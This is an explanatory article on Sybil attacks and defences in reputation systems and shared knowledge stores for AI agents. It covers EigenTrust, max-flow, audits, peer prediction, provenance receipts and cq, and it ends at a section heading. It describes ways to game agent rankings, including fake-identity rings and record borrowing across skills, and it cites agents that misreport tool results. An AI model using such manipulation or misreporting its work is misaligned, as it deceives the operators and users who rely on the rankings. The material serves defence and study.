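1. Each agent rates the others by subtracting the fixes that failed from those that worked. Five of A's fixes worked for C and one failed, so C rates A at 4. All four of X's fixes worked, which also makes 4. One of B's worked and three failed, which makes −2.
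2. Each agent turns its ratings into shares. Negative ratings count as zero, and the agent divides the rest by their total. C therefore gives half of its trust to A, half to X and none to B. Without this step, a fake could gain influence by giving another fake a rating of a million.
3. All the trust starts with participants that the operator knows to be honest, in this case A. In each round, every agent passes 80% of its trust to the agents it has rated, according to their shares, and the other 20% goes back to A.
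4. The rounds continue until the scores stop changing.

Suppose A divides its trust between B and C, B divides its trust between A and C, and X gives everything to A.

| Round | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 52% | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| 3 | 45.6% | 20.8% | 24% | 9.6% |
| Final | 45.8% | 18.3% | 25.6% | 10.3% |

C finishes above B because both A and B trust it, while only A trusts B.

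Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated networks with 63 good participants, three of them trusted from the start. They added malicious participants that always sent fake files, until these made up 70% of the network. With EigenTrust, only about 10% of downloads were fake, even though good participants also passed on a fake file 5% of the time. These attackers did not know each other in advance, but Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust also worked against groups that did.

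EigenTrust assumes that participants who provide good files also give honest ratings. An attacker can exploit this by splitting its identities into two groups. One group provides only good files and uses the reputation it earns to recommend the other, which provides only fake ones.

### How a ring of fakes raises its own score

Suppose X stops trusting A and registers a fake agent called Y, and X and Y then rate only each other. If no trust went back to A, C would keep passing trust to X and none would leave the pair, so X and Y would eventually hold all the trust.

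Returning 20% to A in each round limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. X's score roughly doubles, from 10.3% to 20.2%, which puts it above B (13.0%) and C (18.2%). Y gets another 16.2%.

Adding more fakes would not increase the ring's total of 36.4%. Trust that enters the ring stays for an average of five rounds before it goes back to A, however many fakes share it. The total depends on how much trust honest agents give to X, and X earned C's trust with just four working fixes. Links from honest participants also matter more than the number of fakes in methods that look for fake accounts in social networks.

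The operator could reduce the ring's share of trust by returning more trust to A in each round, but the scores would then depend more on the operator's choice of A and less on the agents' experience. If A belonged to the ring, this would offer no protection.

### Why a rule that treats everyone alike must fail

Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that an attacker can defeat every symmetric scoring rule by copying the honest agents' links, as in the ten-agent network. A rule is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings, so two agents in matching positions always get the same score, whatever their names.

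Suppose A has the highest score under such a rule and X has a lower one. X registers a fake twin of every agent, including itself, and has the twins rate each other exactly as the originals do. A's twin must then get the same score as A. X owns that twin, so X now shares first place without needing a good rating from any honest agent.

*Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which symmetric rules fail even if the attacker can add only one identity. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, is symmetric. So is EigenTrust if trust starts out equally divided among all agents.

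If trust starts with A, the copying attack fails because no honest agent passes trust to the twins. But X still doubled its score with a simple ring, so a rule that starts from a trusted agent can still be manipulated.

### Scoring from one trusted viewpoint

Some scoring rules that start from a trusted agent prevent an attacker from raising its score with fake agents. One of them, max-flow, treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity equals the rating. An agent's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the trusted agent.

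Suppose A is the viewpoint and every positive rating among the four agents is 4. B can receive 4, directly from A. C can receive 8, with 4 directly from A and 4 through B. X can receive 4, all through C. X can create a thousand fakes and connect them with very large pipes, but everything that reaches them has to come through the pipe from C to X, so neither X nor any of the fakes can score more than 4.

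An agent can still improve its rank by lowering another agent's score. If B withdraws its rating of C, C's score falls from 8 to 4, level with B's. Loiseau describes a rule, PathRank, that also prevents this. It ranks agents by the shortest chain of trust from the viewpoint, where a higher rating makes a shorter link. If C ranks above B, C's shortest chain can't pass through B, so B can't lengthen it.

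These rules produce a separate ranking for each viewpoint instead of one public score, and they can't rate an agent that no chain of trust reaches. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for each other.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies max-flow to real payments between AI agents. The data cover 66 million payments, totaling $6.1 million, made through x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services as they request them. Suppose a buyer already pays a weather service and wants to choose a map service. Trust flows from the buyer to the weather service, then to its other customers, and from them to the map services they pay. The amounts paid set the capacity of each link.

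An attacker that sells a bad map service can create fake customers and have them pay it any amount, since the attacker gets the money back. But to connect to the buyer, the fake customers must also pay the weather service, and the attacker loses that money. If they pay the weather service $3 in total, the attacker's score can't exceed 3, however many fake customers there are.

Ramji and colleagues checked how often each rule gave first place to the new provider that a buyer chose next. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to reach a given rank with all 813 buyers in the test.

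| Providers ranked by | Next choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer's known providers | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Flow of payments (best version) | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The flow rule predicted choices about as well as counting shared customers, and manipulating it cost 23 times as much. Reaching the top of a buyer's list cost about $10 per buyer, which would rarely be worth paying in a market where the median payment is one cent. But the largest buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291.

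The guarantee also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker. A service that works well for three months and then starts cheating will have honest customers, and their payments raise its score at no cost to the service. The accuracy test measured what buyers chose, not whether they were satisfied. Ramji and colleagues did the work at Circle, which issues the digital dollars used for most of these payments and so has a commercial interest in payment-based ratings.

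### Starting again under a new name

A bad record deters an agent only if the agent can't escape it. An agent can escape its record by whitewashing, which means abandoning its identity and returning under a new one.

Loiseau's lecture uses a simple game, restated here in dollars. An agent earns $1 from each job it does honestly, or $2 if it takes the payment and delivers nothing. If everyone avoids known cheats, a cheat earns $2 once and then nothing, so an agent that expects enough future work earns more by being honest. But an agent that can rejoin for free under a new name can cheat and earn $2 every time.

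An entry fee of more than $1 removes the advantage, because a cheat has to pay it for every job while an honest agent pays it only once. The network could instead make newcomers do their first job for free. Either way, an honest newcomer loses about as much as a cheat could gain from one extra fraud. If a cheat could gain $500 from some jobs, the fee has to be about $500, unless the network keeps newcomers out of those jobs.

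*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that distrust of newcomers is hard to avoid. If a network treats newcomers better than known cheats, the cheats will rejoin under new names. The paper proves that when participants can freely change their names, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment at first. Entry fees let a network trust newcomers immediately, but they keep out honest participants who expect to earn little.

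As Prost notes, Friedman and Resnick also found a solution, which is to give each person a free pseudonym that they can't replace. Personhood credentials create pseudonyms of this kind, but the network then needs someone to issue the credentials.

EigenTrust gives newcomers and cheats the same score, zero, so a cheat gains nothing by rejoining under a new identity (whitewashing). To let newcomers prove themselves, Kamvar and colleagues give the system a 10% chance of choosing a source with a score of zero. An attacker can capture most of that 10% by creating many fake newcomers. If 90 of the 100 available newcomers are fake, they get 9% of the downloads and honest newcomers get 1%.

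### Capping the harm each identity can do

A store can tolerate some fake identities by limiting how much damage each can do. Resnick and Sami (2007) designed *The Influence Limiter* for systems in which the reader eventually learns the right answer. Each identity starts with a tiny reputation, and its reputation sets how far it can move the store's prediction.

Suppose the store puts the chance that Mill Bridge is open at 80%, and a fake with a reputation of 0.01 reports that it is certainly closed. The prediction moves 1% of the way from 80% to zero, to 79.2%. The bridge turns out to be open. The limiter then compares the fake's report with the prediction just before it, using the squared error:

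change in reputation = 0.01 × (0.2² − 1²) = −0.0096

The fake has lost almost all its reputation, but the squared error of the store's prediction has risen only from 0.0400 to 0.0433. The harm is never greater than the reputation lost, so an identity can't do more total harm than its starting reputation plus what it has earned by improving earlier predictions. If 600 fakes start with a reputation of 0.0001 each, their combined harm before they earn anything is at most 0.06, where 1 is the harm of turning one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one.

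An agent that repeats the current prediction earns nothing, because it hasn't improved the prediction. This addresses one weakness of simply counting confirmations.

This protection also gives honest newcomers little influence at first. If an honest agent's reports would reduce the squared error by 0.2 each time, its reputation grows by 20% per question. It then needs 51 questions to reach full influence from a starting reputation of 0.0001, or 26 from 0.01.

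An attacker can still build a reputation with useful reports and then use it to get a false one believed. The limiter ensures that the false report does no more harm than the earlier reports did good, but it measures both in prediction error. One false report about a flooded bridge may harm drivers much more than fifty correct reports about quiet roads helped them.

*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009), applies a similar idea to recommendations. Each user keeps a private trust score for every voter. When a recommended item turns out to be bad, everyone who voted for it loses trust. When it turns out to be good, its voters gain trust only if the item didn't already have enough support from trusted voters, so fake voters can't build up trust by voting for items that are already sure to be recommended.

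The limit on how many bad recommendations a user can receive grows only with the logarithm of the number of fakes voting on an item. Going from a thousand fakes to a million roughly doubles the part of the limit that depends on the number of fakes. But the method relies on a few honest voters who vote often and share the user's taste. That suits a site where people rate popular articles, but a report about a minor software library might have no such voters.

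Like deposits, both methods work only if someone finds out which reports were true.

### A good record on the wrong task

Even an accurate record can mislead if it concerns a different skill. With a single trust score, an agent can earn a good reputation in one field and misuse it in another. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026) therefore proposes a version of EigenTrust with separate scores for different topics.

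When an agent has a separate score for each kind of task, each score may be based on only a few attempts. The usual remedy is to also use evidence from related skills. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker exploits this remedy.

Suppose a store is choosing an agent for a phone task and also looks at each agent's record on note-taking. Let *n* be the number of phone tasks an agent has done and *s* its average score on them, from 0 to 1. Let *m* and *r* be the same for note-taking, and let *β* be the weight of a note-taking task compared with a phone task. The estimate of the agent's phone skill is

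(*n* × *s* + *β* × *m* × *r*) / (*n* + *β* × *m*)

With *β* at 0.1, ten note-taking tasks count as much as one phone task. An honest agent with 20 tasks of each kind and an average score of 0.9 on both gets an estimate of 0.9.

An attacker that has never done a phone task has an *n* of zero, which leaves

(*β* × *m* × *r*) / (*β* × *m*) = *r*

The weight and the number of tasks both cancel out, so one perfect note-taking task gives the attacker an estimated phone score of 1, and the store ranks the attacker above the honest agent. Reducing *β* to 0.001 or limiting how many easy tasks an agent may do does not change this.

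Xia and Wang tested this on published results for 14 agents built on older models such as GPT-4o. The results came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. Choosing the best agent for each app instead of the best overall raised the average score from 0.743 to 0.784, so separate scores helped somewhat. When the researchers added an attacker with perfect note-taking results and no phone record, the store gave it the phone tasks. Regret, the gap between the true ability of the chosen agent and that of the best one available, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

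The attack works without fake ratings. A program checks every result in this setting, and the attacker really did complete the note-taking task, so verifying its record wouldn't help. Borrowing track records only between skills that tend to go together didn't help either, because agents that are good at note-taking in this benchmark are usually good at phone tasks too, and the attacker benefits from that connection.

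Xia and Wang solve this by borrowing no evidence for an agent that has never attempted the target skill, which brought regret back to 0. But the attacker can get around this by attempting one phone task and failing. After *m* perfect note-taking tasks, its estimate is then 0.1*m* / (1 + 0.1*m*), which is 0.71 for 24 tasks and 0.86 for 64. In the test, the attacker needed 64 to win back the phone tasks.

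When the attacker had two or more failures on record, it didn't succeed within 64 note-taking tasks, the most that Xia and Wang tried. More tasks should still work, because the formula gives the same estimate for 128 tasks with two failures as for 64 tasks with one. An attacker that succeeds at a single easy phone task does even better, because its estimate is 1.

Another possible fix, which Xia and Wang did not test, is to start every agent with some imaginary results. Suppose the store adds ten phone tasks with an average score of 0.5 to each record. The attacker with one perfect note-taking task now gets (5 + 0.1) / (10 + 0.1) ≈ 0.50, while the honest agent gets (5 + 18 + 1.8) / (10 + 20 + 2) ≈ 0.78. The attacker would need 123 perfect note-taking tasks to overtake it. A talented newcomer would also start at 0.5 and have to build up a record like any other agent.

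### Ratings and downloads in real agent markets

The ERC-8004 registries let almost anyone rate an agent. They block an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can use a second account. On Base, Sybil identities seem to have written most of the feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* gives figures for three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
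|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with feedback from flagged reviewers | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

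The choice of measure makes a large difference. On Ethereum, almost three-quarters of reviewers looked fake, but they had rated only about a quarter of the agents that had ratings. The flags are inferred from coordinated behaviour, and a monitoring service that automatically rates thousands of agents from several accounts might look much the same.

Ramji and colleagues put the total number of ratings at fewer than 4,000, which is close to the figure for Ethereum alone, but the three blockchains together had about 155,000.

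Few of the ratings come with evidence. According to *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents risk in payments, more than 98% of the records include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. On each of the three blockchains, one top rating was enough to raise the median rated agent's score above 90.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. To move an agent with *n* ratings from an average of *m* to a target *t*, an attacker can submit a single rating of

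(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. If the registry accepted only ratings from 0 to 100, one hostile rating would lower it by less than 0.1 points, but could still sharply lower the score of an agent with two ratings, the average number on Ethereum. Honest reviewers can also distort the average. On Ethereum, some appear to score out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same label, so a perfect 5 may be counted as 5 out of 100.

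According to the standard itself, averages over all reviewers are open to Sybil attacks, and users should choose whose ratings to count, which amounts to scoring from a trusted viewpoint. But the services meant to assess the reviewers did not yet exist at the time of the study, so an agent new to the market had little basis for choosing.

Download counts are even easier to inflate because a download doesn't require an opinion or a purchase. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a harmless test "skill" to ClawdHub, a public library for the agent now called OpenClaw. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent can install. O'Reilly used automated requests to push the skill's download count above 4,000, making it the most downloaded in the library. O'Reilly reported that developers in seven countries then installed and ran it. It's unclear how many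 did so because of its ranking, since there was no similar skill with an uninflated count for comparison. Each real installation would also have added to the count, much as honest agents' confirmations kept the false software fix on top.

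## Can the reports be checked instead of the reporters?

Some reports can be checked directly. Whether a software fix works doesn't depend on who posted it, so a reader who tests it doesn't need to know how many identities the author holds or who rated them. Xia and Wang point out that once a program has checked a result, it no longer matters which peer passes it on. But some reports require too many resources to check, and others concern events that are over. For these, a store can check a random sample or require evidence of where each report came from, though a report with genuine evidence of its origin can still be false.

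### Repeating the observation

The most direct check is to repeat what the reporter did. Whether a reader can do this depends on the kind of report.

| Report | How to check it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| This code fixes the error | Run it in an isolated copy of the project | Hidden side effects |
| This page gives the function's new name | Fetch the page | The page may have changed |
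| These invoices add up to $4,180 | Repeat the calculation | Very little, given the invoices |
| Mill Bridge is closed | Wait for another van to get there | The water may rise or fall first |
| This supplier cheated me last month | Look for payment and delivery records | The event is over |

A later observation can't always show whether an earlier report was true. If a van finds Mill Bridge dry at 09:30, the 08:10 report of a flood may still have been true. The store should update the entry, but there is no evidence that anyone lied.

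Whether a report is worth checking also depends on what the check costs and how much damage a false report would do. Suppose an isolated test of a fix costs 5 cents and installing a malicious one does $500 of damage. If the test catches every malicious fix, it is worth running whenever more than one fix in 10,000 is malicious. A special trip to check the bridge might cost $20, while a needless detour costs a van $5, so no single driver would make the trip, however doubtful the report. If 100 vans rely on the report, a false one costs them $500 in total, and the trip is worth making once the chance of a false report exceeds 4%. So it makes sense for the store to check reports on behalf of all its readers.

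Passing a test doesn't prove that a fix is safe. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a test validates software only under particular conditions. A package that fixes an error but also copies passwords will pass any test that checks only for that error. The package may also not copy passwords when it detects that it is running in isolation.

It also matters who writes the test. *ExecCritic* (2026) explains that when one agent writes both a fix and its test, a single misreading of the problem can shape both. It therefore gives the two jobs to separate agents and doesn't let the agent that writes the fix change the tests. After training, the pair solved 72.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark, 11.4 percentage points more than the original model solved without tests. But poor tests made the results worse, and two agents can still share a misreading. In a shared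 store, a reader should at least not rely on a test the poster supplied.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a program that fetches every web page an agent cites and repeats its calculations. This adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. The program caught 78.4% of the invented sources in artificial test cases, and missed some because sites limited requests, blocked certain regions or changed their pages. An attacker who runs a cited site could also show the program a different page from the one other agents see.

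### Random audits

A store that can't check every report can check some at random. Suppose it audits 5% of reports and bans any identity it catches lying. A single false report goes undetected 95% of the time, but the chance that 50 from one identity all go undetected is only 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰). If the attacker files each of the 50 under a new identity, it loses just one identity in twenty on average, and 47 or 48 reports survive.

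Audits therefore deter an attacker only if identities cost something. An identity that lies until the store catches it gets an average of 0.95/0.05 = 19 false reports through first. If each is worth $1 to the attacker, an identity has to cost more than $19 to make lying unprofitable. If identities cost one cent, the store would have to audit more than 99% of reports.

A ban after one wrong report would also remove many honest agents. If an honest agent is wrong 20% of the time, each of its reports has a 1% chance of being both wrong and audited. Over 50 reports, the agent has a 39% chance of a ban. The store could wait for several errors before banning an agent, but it audits only two or three of those 50 reports on average, too few to distinguish a careless agent from a dishonest one.

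Audits also do little against an attacker that needs to succeed only once. In the attack with a malicious software fix, seven identities made one post and six confirmations. If the store audits each of these with 5% probability, it has a 30% chance of checking at least one. Even then, the audit has to happen before agents install the package.

A store can audit more effectively by focusing on the entries that agents read most. If 100 of its 10,000 entries account for 90% of searches, checking all 100 takes a fifth of the effort of a 5% audit. The store should still check some of the others at random, so that an attacker can't tell which obscure entries are safe to falsify.

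### Using a few trusted answers to judge all the others

Audits can also help a store judge reports that it never checks. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. Many raters each rate a few randomly assigned items. Some raters are reliable, but they may be a minority, and the rest may conspire with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The manager can personally rate a few items.

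The method relies on reliable raters mostly agreeing with each other. In a simplified example, a thousand agents report on many bridges, and only 200 of the agents are honest and never make mistakes. The 800 fakes can win every majority vote, and a truth-discovery method would learn to trust them. Instead, the store looks for separate groups of at least 200 agents that agree among themselves. There can be at most five such groups, and one of them contains the honest agents.

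The operator now checks ten bridges at random. A false group that is wrong about half of all bridges has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten results. A group that lies about one bridge in ten has a 35% chance. The operator needs 44 checks to bring that below 1%, although such a group would do less harm if it got through.

These checks are necessary because, as with truth discovery, no one can tell from the reports alone which group is right when honest raters are in the minority. Steinhardt and colleagues note that an attacker can copy the honest raters' pattern but shuffle the items, so that the fake raters say about Weir Road what the honest ones say about Mill Bridge.

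Real raters also leave most items unrated, and two raters may not have rated any of the same items. The algorithm therefore estimates a complete table of each rater's favourite items. It looks for a table that fits the known ratings but contains few distinct patterns, because all reliable raters should have nearly the same favourites.

Let *α* be the share of raters who are reliable, *β* the share of items the manager wants to select, and *ε* the acceptable loss in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The method succeeds with 99% probability if, leaving out constant factors,

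- each rater rates 1 / (*β* × *α*³ × *ε*⁴) items, and
- the manager rates log(1 / (*αβε*)) / (*β* × *ε*²) items.

The number of ratings needed from the manager and from each rater doesn't grow with the size of the collection, but both numbers can be large. If 20% of raters are reliable and the manager wants the better half of the items with a loss of at most 0.1, the formulas give about 900 ratings for the manager and 2.5 million for each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues think that the number for each rater could probably be reduced and that the manager's is close to the minimum.

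*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extended the idea to many other kinds of estimate. Suppose 100 agents report delays of around 10 minutes at a bridge and 100 others report around 40. No calculation can identify the honest half, but list-decodable learning can return both answers and guarantee that one is about right. Semi-verified learning then uses a small amount of trusted data to choose from the list. Here, one measured delay would be enough. In general, the amount of trusted data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from ten candidates to a thousand roughly triples it.

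The approach works because false data that resemble the honest data can't shift the answer far, and false data that differ a lot form a separate cluster. For an average, the error is at most about *σ*/√*α*, where *σ* measures how much honest reports vary, again leaving out constants and small factors. With a *σ* of 3 minutes and a quarter of the reports honest (*α* = 1/4), that is about 6 minutes. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced only rough candidates, so the answer chosen using the trusted data was rough too.

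The honest share can be tiny if there are enough reporters. In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) considered reviewers who each answer ten yes-or-no questions, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. If more than one reviewer in 1,024 is honest and makes no mistakes, the true set appears more often than one time in 1,024. The attacker can't make all the other sets appear that often too, so the store can rule out at least one set for every ten questions. Combining these exclusions leaves a few possible solutions, and the store can select the right one using a fixed number of verified answers. If honest reviewers are right only 80% of the time, more than one reviewer in 110 has to be honest.

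However, the number of reviewers has to exceed the tenth power of the number of questions, so a store with 1,000 questions would need more than 10³⁰ reviewers. If each reviewer answered only two questions, about a million reviewers might be enough, but then more than a quarter of them would have to be honest.

All these guarantees are theorems about idealised data. The method by Steinhardt and colleagues assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and rate items chosen at random, but agents report on the roads they happen to use and often make the same mistakes because they run the same model. An attacker can also lower the honest share *α* by registering more identities. If it falls from 20% to 1%, the method needs 8,000 times as many ratings from each rater.

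### Paying reporters to agree

Peer prediction is designed to encourage honesty without trusted answers. It rewards each participant according to how well its report predicts another participant's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the original version, which Miller and colleagues published in 2005. They showed that when participants share the same prior beliefs, honesty is the best strategy for each of them if all the others are honest.

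In a simple version, two agents report on a bridge, and each earns $1 if their reports match. If both look at the bridge and are right 80% of the time, their reports match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If both always report "closed" without looking, their reports match every time and they earn more.

Newer versions subtract the agreement expected by chance, given how often each agent gives each answer. Two agents that always report "closed" then earn $1 − $1 = $0. If half of all bridges are closed, honest agents earn an average of $0.68 − $0.50 = $0.18 per report. But two agents could agree to report "closed" for every bridge whose name starts with a letter from A to M and "open" for the rest. They would always match, and if half of the names start with those letters, they would earn $1 − $0.50 = $0.50 per report.

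*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proved that no payment rule can guarantee that honesty always earns the most if it only compares participants' reports and has no prior knowledge of how honest reports are distributed. Students who grade each other's essays, for example, could agree to grade by length or formatting without reading the essays. Coordination is even easier for a Sybil attacker, who controls both of the reports being compared.

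Gao and colleagues recommend random checks instead. The operator compares some reports, chosen at random, with a trusted evaluator's and pays for agreement. It pays a fixed amount for the rest. A participant's pay then doesn't depend on other participants' reports, so participants have no reason to coordinate. Gao and colleagues proved that random checks alone needed fewer trusted evaluations than random checks combined with any applicable peer-prediction method they knew of. A system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

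If looking at the bridge costs an agent 10 cents and raises its accuracy from 50% to 80%, a store that checks 5% of reports has to pay a bonus of more than 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.30) = $6.67 for each checked report that is right. That may persuade lazy agents to look, but it won't stop an attacker who expects to gain $50,000 from a lie. The fixed payments also give people a reason to register more identities.

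Peer prediction may still save money where trusted answers are expensive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) measures how many checks a peer-prediction method can replace. A score of 1 means the method does as well as checking every answer, and 0 means it does no better than paying people at random. Several ordinary workers may cost less than one expert, so even a moderate score could be useful if the workers don't collude.

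*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied the idea to language models. A small model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first alone and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made less truthful. The retrained model regained most of its lost truthfulness, even though the scoring model had only 135 million parameters.

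However, their guarantee has the same weakness in an open store. Honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest, and the proof assumes that each participant has a single private answer, which leaves out irrelevant signals such as a bridge's name. When participants' prior beliefs differ, Qiu and colleagues also require a large pool that independently represents the whole population. An attacker with many identities can fill such a pool with copies of itself.

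### Evidence of where a report came from

A store can also ask for evidence of a report's provenance. The kinds of evidence differ in what they prove.

| Evidence | What it proves | What may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Signed report | Which key signed it, and that nobody has changed it since | Anything in the report |
| Signed log of tool calls | What the agent's tools returned, if the signer is honest | The tools' output |
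| Receipt from an outside service | What the service recorded about a call | The service's own record |
| Web proof | That a site sent this text | The text |
| Hardware attestation | Which program ran | The program's input |

Signatures are more useful when they separate what an agent observed from what it wrote. In *Epistemic Guard* (2026), the software can sign the result of a tool call but cannot sign the model's prose or untrusted text that a tool returns. A reader can then tell a recorded result from a remark the model added.

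Basu's system uses signed receipts to catch agents that misreport their own work. The software that runs an agent signs a receipt for each tool call with a key that the model can't access. Another program compares the agent's answer with the receipts, so it can catch an agent that claims to have found five emails when the tool returned three. In 1,800 artificial cases, the system detected 91% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 4% of clean answers, while adding about 12 milliseconds per response. Answers marked "fully verified" were right 98.7% of the time. Most of the remaining errors came from tools that had returned wrong data.

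Receipts for tool calls help when an honest owner's agent makes a mistake. They do little against an attacker who runs their own agents, because the attacker also holds the signing key and can create a receipt for a tool call that never happened. Basu's receipts also use a shared secret key, so anyone able to verify them could forge them too.

Operators can also leave out records. In *CATP* (2026), signed receipts show whether an agent had permission for an action. Each receipt comes with the day's log up to that point, but it proves nothing about later entries or other logs that the operator keeps private.

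### Receipts from the other side

A service that an agent calls can sign the receipt instead. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a system in which the service records the call, encrypts the record for the agent's owner and publishes it in a log that outsiders monitor for tampering. Someone who takes over the agent can't forge these receipts without a service's key. On a laptop, each 467-byte receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to verify.

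As Figuera acknowledges, an agent that calls no service leaves no receipts, a service can collude with the agent's operator, and the log's operator can withhold some of the matching entries. Services also have little reason to take part, and none had adopted Sello when Figuera wrote. For a shared store, the owner would have to decrypt and publish the receipts. Even then, a receipt from a payment service could show that a buyer paid a supplier, but not that the goods never arrived.

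### Proving what a web page said

An agent can't normally prove what it read on a website. A secure connection protects a page on its way to the agent, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the site doesn't sign the page. The agent could therefore invent text and claim it came from the site.

A web proof solves this by adding a notary to the connection. The agent and the notary each hold part of the secret needed to communicate with the site, so neither can complete the session alone, but only the agent can read the page. The notary signs a commitment to the session, which fixes its contents without revealing them, and the agent can later reveal selected parts for others to check. According to *πCreds* (2026), several systems for proving where web data came from are already in production and require no changes to the websites.

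Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, measured how much web proofs slow down agents that call language models over the internet. The first call took about 15% to 80% longer. By the 32nd message of a conversation, each call took two to eight times as long as normal, because every message included the whole conversation so far. Routing the request through secure hardware that records the exchange was faster, adding at most about 20% to the normal time. That hardware handles the unencrypted text, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it mainly for public data such as prices. A road authority's closure page would also be suitable.

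Both methods assume that the website's content is true. An attacker can put a false claim on its own site and then produce a valid proof that the site published it. Grigor and colleagues also warn that someone could reuse an old proof or show only the results that suit them. A genuine proof from last month's flood could make Mill Bridge look closed today unless the store also requires a recent timestamp.

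### Proving which program ran

Secure hardware can provide evidence about the agent itself. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer where the owner can't secretly alter a running program. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how such hardware can produce an attestation, which proves to someone who can't inspect the machine that the expected program is running. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes an attestation for a whole task, covering the model, the agent's code, the user's input and rules, and the result. It also includes a one-time number from the user, so nobody can pass off an old result as new.

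Attestation is fairly quick. In *EnclaveX* (2026), attesting both the main processor and the graphics chip took about 1.18 seconds, about 1% longer than the hardware's built-in version. Proving the model's calculation mathematically would avoid having to trust the hardware's maker, but it is far slower. Grigor and colleagues cite a time of about 15 seconds for a network with 61,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model.

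Attackers have extracted keys from secure hardware, and even a perfect attestation doesn't show how many people are running the agents. One owner could run 600 unmodified copies of an approved agent, each with a valid attestation. The owner could also give an unmodified agent a false input, such as an old photograph of the flooded bridge. The agent would correctly conclude from the photograph that the bridge was closed, and the hardware would attest to that result.

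Recording everything on a blockchain doesn't solve this problem. Zhu, Li and colleagues point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) that a blockchain can make a record hard to alter but can't determine whether its contents are true.

Provenance can still help a store count evidence correctly. If ten agents report Mill Bridge closed and their proofs all lead to the same page on the road authority's website, the store can count them as one source. A van's own recent photograph would add a second source. An attacker could publish the same false claim on ten websites, and the store would then have to find out who runs them.

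## How do the defences work together in a real shared store?

The defences work as a series of checks, each of which can catch what others miss, but several fail together if the store can't tell which accounts share an owner. Mozilla.ai's cq, the shared store for coding agents, is a good test case because its plans combine many of the defences described so far, although few were running when its public version opened in 2026.

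### How an entry moves through cq

An entry in cq is a short record with a summary, an explanation, a recommended action and tags such as "payments". The project's proposal, *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), gives an example entry about the payment company Stripe. When an agent sends too many requests, Stripe's reply has a success code and mentions the error only in the text. The entry's recommended action is to check the text before assuming the request worked.

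An agent searches cq before it starts unfamiliar work and proposes an entry when it learns something new. Under the instructions in *cq Skill*, the agent confirms entries it has verified and flags those that are wrong or out of date.

These actions change the entry's confidence score, which starts at 0.5 according to *Quickstart*, a guide for new users. An independent review of the code, titled *cq*, found that each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag subtracts 0.15. Search results appear in order of relevance multiplied by confidence. An entry with a relevance of 0.8 and two confirmations scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so it ranks above a perfectly relevant new entry (1 × 0.5 = 0.50).

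An entry can reach three levels.

1. Local: the entry stays on the developer's machine.
2. Organisation: a human reviewer approves the entry, and all the organisation's agents can then find it.
3. Public: reviewers for the public store, the Global Commons, accept the entry, reject it or merge it with similar ones. The contributor keeps the original in every case.

Wilson's plan has two routes to the public level. Companies would have their own reviewers check entries first, while individuals could nominate local entries directly and get a lighter review.

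### What was running when cq exchange opened

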